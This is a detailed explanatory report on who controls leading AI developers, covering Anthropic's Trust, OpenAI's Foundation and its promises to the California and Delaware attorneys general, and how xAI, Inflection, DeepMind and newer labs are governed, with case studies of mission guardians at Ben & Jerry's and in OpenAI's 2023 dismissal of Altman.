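The case for founder control is strongest when investors are pressing for a risky release and the founders want to resist. The structure protects the public much less when the founders want the release themselves. The trustees would need the seventh director's support, and might have to rely on employees not to help the founders overrule them. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

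The balance of power will change again as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. Class A investors would then decide the general vote and elect three directors, but the Trust would still choose most of the board. This would resolve the concern that founders could overrule the trustees, but the company would be controlled by people who choose their own successors.

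## Who controls OpenAI since it became a public benefit corporation?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove any of them, a power Anthropic's Trust does not have over Anthropic's whole board. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly oversee themselves. The Foundation's charitable status may protect the public as much as its votes do, because it lets the attorneys general of Delaware and California go to court on the public's behalf.

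### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit without shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and not to advance "the private gain of any person".

In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their investment, and kept the right to all profits above the caps. Microsoft later invested more than $13 billion and, as The Decoder reports, had a claim on roughly 49% of the profits.

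In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had begun a review that October. Not For Private Gain's letter urged her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene.

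OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that, after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general, the nonprofit's board had decided to stay in control. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

Some critics still opposed the restructuring. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Not For Private Gain objected that the directors of a standard PBC would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's charter created one. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, with a charter that creates this duty only for safety and security decisions.

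The table is based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit's control** | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the PBC's directors and can block actions on safety and security |
| **If profit and the mission conflict** | Mission comes first | Directors balance them | Mission only on safety and security, balance on everything else |
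| **Investors' returns** | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| **Nonprofit's financial interest** | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26% at first, plus a warrant |
| **AGI, once developed** | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special rule | No special rule |

### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation's board can also vote to remove them at any time.

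Other shareholders have less power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation owns 26%, investors would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds without it. They could then remove three of the nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

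Investors have little chance of taking over the board, though the threat of removal might discourage a director from putting the mission first. Microsoft owned about 27% of the company after the restructuring, slightly more than the Foundation, but cannot appoint any directors.

The Foundation can veto a sale or a change of mission. It can also block the PBC from issuing more Class N shares, or most new shares that carry a vote in electing directors. OpenAI would need the Foundation's agreement to give its executives an equivalent of Anthropic's Class F share.

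### The end of the profit caps

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion. Employees, former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, or about $190 billion, if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money.

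All shareholders now share in the company's growth, with no cap on their returns. Under the old rules, an early investor who had put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investment would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the nonprofit Foundation would have received the other $2 billion. The Foundation has given up its claim on profits above the cap in exchange for a larger share of profits below it.

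People disagree about whether the nonprofit received enough in return. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, because it was giving up a claim that could be worth trillions if AGI went well.

OpenAI points to the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The Foundation will receive these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it will receive more of them the further the price exceeds that level. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise from the 2025 price would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to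 shares valued at $26.8 billion.

Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction, and Bonta would approve it only if it was financially fair to the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot easily check its fairness because, as of November 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the old caps or how many shares the warrant could give the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favoring speed over caution. But a few months' delay should have little effect on the share price 15 years later, unless it made OpenAI lose its place in the market. The Foundation's existing shares create a more immediate conflict. In the earlier example of a risky release, a 22.3% shareholder would expect to gain about $0.9 billion, while the people the Foundation exists to serve would expect to lose $10 billion.

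### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI made nearly identical promises to California and Delaware, which in return did not oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's memorandum has 28 clauses.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the headquarters of both organizations in California |
| 2 and 7 | Let the Foundation appoint and remove directors, and get its written approval for major changes |
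| 3 and 4 | Give the PBC the nonprofit's mission and publish the OpenAI Charter |
| 5 and 6 | Have the Foundation's directors serve its charitable purpose, with duties to the mission and the public |
| 8 | Consider only the mission on safety and security issues |
| 9 to 11 | Keep the Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation, with power to halt releases |
| 12 | Continue to reduce AI's risks to teenagers and others |
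| 13 | Give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| 14 | Have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year |
| 15 and 16 | Have a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, and only independent directors on its audit, pay and nominating committees |
| 17 and 18 | Publish an annual report on the mission and meet regularly with the attorney general's office |
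| 19 and 20 | Give 21 days' notice of certain changes and pay for experts to review them |
| 21 | Train directors who sit on both boards in their separate duties every year |
| 22 to 28 | Accept legal terms on accuracy, disputes and how the agreement ends |

Several of the clauses depend on the judgment of the people they are meant to restrain. The PBC's board decides which of its own directors count as independent, and the PBC's chief compliance officer helps run the training on loyalty to the nonprofit. Clause 13 is firmer, because the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two sides disagree about what resources it needs.

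### The committee that can stop a release

The mission-only rule in clause 8 also binds the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and the PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

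The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, is not allowed to sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, was joining both the Foundation's board and the committee.

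This committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's Trust does. It could block a risky release without a vote by OpenAI's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees would in most cases have to persuade four of the company's seven directors to delay one.

The contract and a September 2024 resolution by the nonprofit's board define the committee's power. Neither document is public, so the limits of that power are unclear. The committee's authority also depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security". The Foundation's board can presumably also change who serves on its committee.

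The committee may have trouble using the power it has. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

### Notice, and how long the promises last

The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to any of the following:

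- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N shares
- moving either headquarters out of California

The 21-day period starts only once the attorney general has all the important facts. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though clause 11 does not specify how many days in advance. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

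Receiving notice does not give California's attorney general a veto. If OpenAI went ahead despite an objection, the attorney general would have to ask a court to stop it. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The memorandum does not clearly require 21 days' notice of an amendment that removes the mission-only rule for safety decisions without changing the words of the mission. But the Foundation would have to approve the amendment, and removing the rule would probably breach clause 8.

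The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. However, the Foundation's right to appoint directors and its veto over major changes last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and under clause 2, the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. If it gave them up, the memorandum would remain in force without two of its most important protections. The board would have to justify the decision as good for the mission, and the attorneys general could sue if they disagreed.

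### Why a charity has a public enforcer

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to sue. A cancer charity, for example, may exist for patients who have not yet fallen ill. The law therefore lets a state's attorney general act for a charity's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

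California's attorney general has authority over OpenAI as well, because the state supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even those incorporated elsewhere. No attorney general has this kind of authority over Anthropic, because neither the company nor its Trust is a charity.

The attorneys general can reach the company only through the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed, or failed to remove, PBC directors who undermined the mission. They could also act if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. They could not use their authority over charities to overrule the PBC on matters the Foundation does not control, such as subscription prices.

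Before 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business, so the attorneys general could in principle examine many more of its decisions. In practice their oversight may be closer now, because they have specific promises to enforce and California's office can meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter.

They would still find it hard to win a case over a release that the committee had honestly considered, because courts usually defer to a charity's directors when they act carefully and in good faith. Evidence that commercial pressure had influenced the decision would help. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons in writing whenever it makes an important decision.

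Both attorneys general are elected, so enforcement also depends on the priorities of whoever holds the office. Jennings has said her staff are "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public.

### Nine people on both boards

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overstated this, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, although Altman returned within days. But his concern applies more to the current board, because so many of its members also sit on the board of the business.

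Kolter and Christiano would need at least four more votes on the Foundation's board to replace the company's directors for approving a dangerous release, and all of those votes would have to come from people who are company directors themselves.

Many of the directors also do business with OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The heads of the banks Nubank and BNY joined in July, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

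OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". One advantage shared directors have over Anthropic's trustees is that they see the company's information without asking for it.

But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because Kolter receives the same information as an observer, without a vote at the company. OpenAI could make every Foundation director an observer and still have two separate boards.

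Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation its second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, called this the "bare minimum". California's clause refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which suggests that one of the existing members would leave the PBC's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead, so the number of people serving on both boards did not fall. However, an outside safety researcher is probably more independent than a director who had just spent a year on the company's board.

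The Foundation could act more independently if it had its own leadership and staff. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a finance chief and a director of operations for the Foundation, and said it was looking for an executive director. It had not announced one by September. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A chair with this view may be slow to use the Foundation's power over the company.

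### The word "safely"

OpenAI's older tax filings described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". A later filing left out "safely", and Gioino (2026) reported concerns that the company would give safety less weight as it pursued profit.

Removing the word "safely" had less legal effect than it might seem. The purpose in the nonprofit's articles, as Not For Private Gain quoted it in April 2025, already lacked the word, and clause 3 kept that purpose in place. The attorneys general also secured the mission-only rule, which gives directors a clearer instruction about safety than the word did.

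Still, a mission to benefit humanity "safely" would apply to everything the company did, while the mission-only rule covers only decisions that OpenAI classes as safety or security issues. The missing word "safely" could therefore have helped in disputes over other decisions.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to undo the restructuring and have Altman removed through a private lawsuit. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion.

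In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had sued after the legal deadline for his claims, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and any appeal would have to overcome the finding on timing before a court could consider that question.

The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not prevent them from enforcing OpenAI's promises. But it removed the most serious private challenge to the new structure, three weeks before OpenAI announced its first step toward a stock market listing.

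### The planned listing and pressure for looser terms

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed papers with the SEC to list its shares. It had not chosen a date and warned that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner.

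Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since new investors could buy shares without gaining the right to appoint directors. But OpenAI might want to rearrange its share classes before listing, as Anthropic did. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive. As of September 2026, the group knew of no amendment to the PBC's charter and no event that had required 21 days' notice.

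Fried, whose article with Reiter compared OpenAI's structure with Anthropic's, expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms. The company would have some bargaining power because an attorney general might not want to drive away its business. According to California's memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits.

Bonta has promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and the company cannot end the memorandum without his office's agreement. But clause 27 requires only the written consent of both sides, so a future attorney general could agree to end it without a court hearing or any chance for the public to object.

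## What have other AI developers chosen, and how easily can they change it?

OpenAI is unusual in needing a state attorney general's agreement to end its promises to the public. Most of its large competitors never put such promises in their charters. Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, are ordinary corporations. A developer that is a public benefit corporation can usually give up that status if its board and shareholders agree. xAI did so about fourteen months after its founding, and this became public a year later.

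### xAI drops its benefit status

Musk formed X.AI Corp. on March 9, 2023, according to Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume (2023). Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* (The Information) that the company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. Its purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". This phrase appears in many states' benefit corporation laws and doesn't mention AI.

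Nevada required more openness than Delaware does. The Decoder reported that xAI would have to get a yearly outside assessment of its effects on society and publish a report.

xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes a CNBC investigation. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. xAI also announced $6 billion of new funding that month, but it gave no public reason for the change, so any link to the funding is a guess.

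CNBC's report came out in 2025. In May of that year, an Associated Press article in Fortune (2025) still listed xAI alongside Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a year after xAI had stopped being one. Anyone could have checked the Nevada records, but journalists rarely have a reason to look up a company's legal form twice. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker in a discussion of OpenAI that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little, and xAI illustrates this better than OpenAI does.

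The public probably lost less than the headlines suggested. A duty to balance interests is hard to enforce even while it applies, so the most concrete loss was the yearly report.

The change also came up indirectly at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI's lawyer got Musk to confirm that xAI was a for-profit business, Piedmont Exedra reports. This alone proved little, since a benefit corporation is also for-profit. The lawyer also asked why Musk had never formed a nonprofit to develop AGI if nonprofit ownership mattered so much. Musk answered that he had created OpenAI, and added, "Why would I create another one?"

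### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In May, Musk announced that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* later reported that he had completed the merger and that xAI no longer existed as a legal entity.

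SpaceX is a Texas corporation with no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of the total vote after the company's stock market listing, enough to choose the remaining directors as well.

SpaceX's shareholders also have much less power to sue than Anthropic's. SpaceX told investors that its bylaws would allow a derivative suit only by shareholders who together owned at least 3% of the company. At the expected offer price of $135, that is about $53 billion of shares, compared with $2 million for a suit over the balancing duty at Anthropic. They would have to sue in Texas's business court, without a jury. To hold a director liable, they would have to prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct,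 a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

These rules protect cautious directors as well as reckless ones. If SpaceX's board held back the risky model in the earlier example, giving up an expected $4 billion, an investor who sued would have almost no chance of winning damages. In practice, SpaceX's directors may have nearly as much freedom to put safety first as a PBC's directors do. But Musk chooses them, so they are likely to use that freedom only if he wants them to.

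Musk's pay gives him a large stake in SpaceX's growth. Before the merger, xAI had promised him shares if its value rose. SpaceX replaced that award with 302 million Class B shares, worth about $41 billion at $135 each. He earns them in stages as SpaceX's market value rises from about $1.1 trillion to $6.6 trillion, but only if the company also builds enormous data centers in space. None of the conditions concerns safety. He can vote the shares before he earns them.

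### Inflection's staff move to Microsoft

A developer can remain a PBC but lose most of the people whose work its charter was meant to govern. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI, a PBC that made the chatbot Pi, in 2022. The company raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business.

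Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to use its models. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. It kept its name, its charter and its duty to the public, and began selling AI services to businesses. Its former employees continued building AI at Microsoft, whose directors had no such duty.

If Microsoft had bought Inflection outright, Inflection's shareholders would normally have voted on the merger, and its directors would have had to weigh the public's interests in deciding whether to recommend it. The directors had the same duty when they approved the license, but they could not have made the staff stay. Employees can resign at any time, and California, where Inflection was based, does not enforce most agreements against joining a competitor. Investors who had just got their money back also had little reason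 to sue.

In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring the team and licensing the technology together counted as a merger, but allowed the deal because it did not expect harm to competition. Public benefit law has no similar rule that would transfer a company's duties to whoever hires its staff.

A charter could close part of this gap by requiring mission guardians to approve any license of a company's most capable models. Anthropic's pre-listing charter required the company to warn the Trust before transferring such a model. Neither measure would stop researchers from leaving with what they know.

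### DeepMind asks Google for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to get legal protection for their mission after selling their company. Google bought the London AI lab in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for more independence.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the talks. The managers' proposals included separating part of DeepMind from Google and adopting a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

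Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 without granting DeepMind the independence it wanted. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board might catch mistakes, but it would be a weak check on Google.

The main problem for DeepMind's founders was that Google already owned the company. They had no shareholder vote to change its legal form, so they could do little except persuade Google or threaten to leave. In 2021, Anthropic's founders agreed with investors on a future trust. The founders still controlled the company then, and investors who disliked the idea could decline to invest.

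DeepMind has since become more closely tied to its owner. Google merged it with another of its AI teams in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was not getting a new chief executive and was losing some of its independence as power shifted to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson described the change as an expanded role for Hassabis, focused on science and long-term strategy.

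### Two newer developers started by former OpenAI leaders

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation, eWeek reports. By July it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Its Wikipedia article still described it as a public benefit corporation in March 2026.

Thinking Machines Lab's reported voting rules matter more than its legal form. Fortune (2025) describes reporting by The Information that a deal would let Murati win every board vote, and that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times as many votes as standard shares. The company declined to comment. At that ratio, founders who owned 1% of a company would have slightly more than half of the votes.

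If the final terms matched these reports, Murati and her co-founders could both propose and approve ending the company's public benefit status. Until then, all the directors would have the balancing duty, but Murati's view of the right balance would prevail. The investor Nnamdi Okike told Fortune that such power over a board "invalidates the core function of the board" and was unlikely to spread, because most investors would refuse it.

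Thinking Machines has also lost co-founders. Contrary Research reports that Andrew Tulloch left within a year for Meta, which is not a PBC. In January 2026 the company fired its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Within about an hour of Murati's statement, OpenAI, which is also a PBC, announced that Zoph was joining it. Luke Metz, another co-founder, went to OpenAI at the same time.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Reuters reported that the company had an ordinary for-profit structure when it raised its first $1 billion that September. It has said little publicly about its founders' voting rights.

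The company instead promised that its business model would keep safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A company with no products has no customers demanding a release, so the plan could reduce the pressure on its directors. But its leaders can change the plan without amending the charter. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Sutskever said the company might release its work gradually.

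### Who could change each company's form?

The last column of the table covers both giving up public benefit status and adopting it.

| Developer | Legal form | Who picks the directors | Who can change the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | The Trust picks three of seven and nominates a fourth; the founders' votes decide the rest | The board and the founders, perhaps with the Trust's consent |
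| OpenAI | PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | The board and shareholders, with the Foundation's approval |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Probably its founders | Probably its founders |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary company when last reported | Not disclosed | Its board and shareholders |
| Google | Ordinary company, owned by Alphabet | At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have just over half of the votes | Alphabet's board, with Page and Brin |
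| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg | The board and Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Ordinary company | Elon Musk | The board and Musk |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | Shareholders, none of whom has control | The board and shareholders |

Founders control several of the ordinary companies as firmly as they control any PBC. Zuckerberg and Musk can already resist investors who want a risky release, and they could probably turn their companies into PBCs. But converting would not give anyone the power to overrule them.

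### Will other developers choose mission guardians?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians override investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Only Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's chose this arrangement, since OpenAI inherited it from its origins as a nonprofit. Companies such as Bosch and Patagonia also answer to an organization with a mission, but they have no outside investors to override. An AI developer can't easily copy them, because it needs far more money than most companies can raise without selling shares.

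In May 2026 the two authors predicted that few companies would choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They warned regulators not to expect most developers to appoint guardians voluntarily, and argued that guardians at one or two companies would do little good if rivals took the opportunities those companies gave up.

Anthropic's listing six months later showed that investors will put money into a company with guardians. The offering raised more than the roughly $75 billion that SpaceX, which had no guardians, had planned to raise in June. But this is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic's founders and employees together can apparently overrule the Trust, and the founders kept control of most shareholder votes. Founders starting a company today could ask investors for the same control without creating a trust. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, may soon face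 this choice, since he and several colleagues are leaving to start a company with Google as an investor.

Fan and Nguyen, two law professors writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. The requirement would still apply if a company gave up its PBC status, as xAI did. But a founder who picked the directors would also be picking the committee's members, so its independence would depend on who was eligible to serve and who could remove them. If only one state adopted the requirement, companies could also incorporate elsewhere, as Laster warned in the Meta case. xAI started in Nevada and is now part of a Texas corporation, so its duties have never depended on Delaware law.

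## What happened when mission guardians defied investors?

Fried and Reiter know of two occasions when mission guardians openly defied a company's investors, and the guardians lost both times. In 2021 the directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to end its sales in Israeli settlements, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive. These failures are Fried and Reiter's main evidence for their prediction that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove.

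### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors, answer to nobody else, and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They call guardians "fully insulated" if investors cannot remove them, and "partly insulated" if a large enough majority of investors can.

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. A company can reward ordinary directors when its share price rises, but nobody can measure benefits to humanity well enough to pay guardians for producing them. Nor can anyone outside the guardians' own group dismiss them for poor judgment.

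In the worst result, called "double trouble", guardians hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. This is a failure even by the guardians' own standards, whereas guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission are arguably doing their job.

### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli licence

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to share power with an independent board.

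Under the agreement, Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board protected the company's social mission and brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways that a majority of directors reasonably thought would damage its integrity. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another.

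For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. If they are right, the arrangement could protect a community at some cost to the owner without a public fight.

The public fight was over the licence Avi Zinger had held since the late 1980s to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel. He also supplied Israeli settlements in territory that Israel captured in 1967, and the directors wanted those sales to end. Zinger apparently had little choice, because Israeli law doesn't let a company that sells in Israel refuse to sell in the settlements.

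On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to the promise and told NBC so the same day.

Unilever took most of the backlash. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of these states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued both companies. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, urged the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott.

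The directors had tried to let Zinger's licence expire. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the settlements under its Hebrew and Arabic names, which made him the owner of the business there.

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. A later amendment set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. By November 2024 the directors were suing again, partly over which groups should get the money.

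Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' service, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

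### How much did the dispute cost Unilever?

Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The shares lost 8% in the first week and more than a fifth within six months. But two other events probably explain much of the fall.

On July 22, 2021, three days after the announcement, Unilever warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its profit margins, and its shares fell by as much as 6%. The company had been worth about $150 billion, so it lost up to $9 billion that day. It lost about $12 billion over the whole week, which leaves about $3 billion for the other days. That $3 billion is only a rough guide to the cost of the dispute, which may also have contributed to the fall on July 22.

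In January 2022, just before the six months ended, investors learned that Unilever had offered £50 billion for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Unilever's shares fell about 7% in a day. When Jope announced his retirement that September, Reuters mentioned the GSK "debacle" and Peltz's arrival on the board in its headline.

The states' decisions to sell probably mattered less. Gioino puts the pension funds' holdings at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of the company, and other investors bought whatever the funds sold.

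Fried and Reiter mention Unilever's disappointing results but emphasize that it lost billions of dollars of market value during the battle, "far more than the value of Ben & Jerry's itself". Unilever certainly paid legal fees and lost managers' time and some goodwill in the dispute. The dispute may have cost shareholders a few billion dollars, but the share price doesn't prove this, and a loss of $20 billion is very unlikely. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

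### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit fully controlled the business and had six directors. Two were Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman, who had both helped found OpenAI. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

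These four dismissed Altman on November 17. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for them to do their job.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 17 | The board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
| November 19 | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. |
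| November 20 | About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns. |
| November 22 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return as chief executive and that all the directors except D'Angelo will step down. |

OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money. The company had told investors to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

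But the directors had done little to prepare anyone for Altman's firing. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of it only minutes beforehand. Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for his return. Even Sutskever and Murati signed the employees' letter.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI later that year and started rival AI companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors may have made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while most of the directors and some of the most cautious researchers left.

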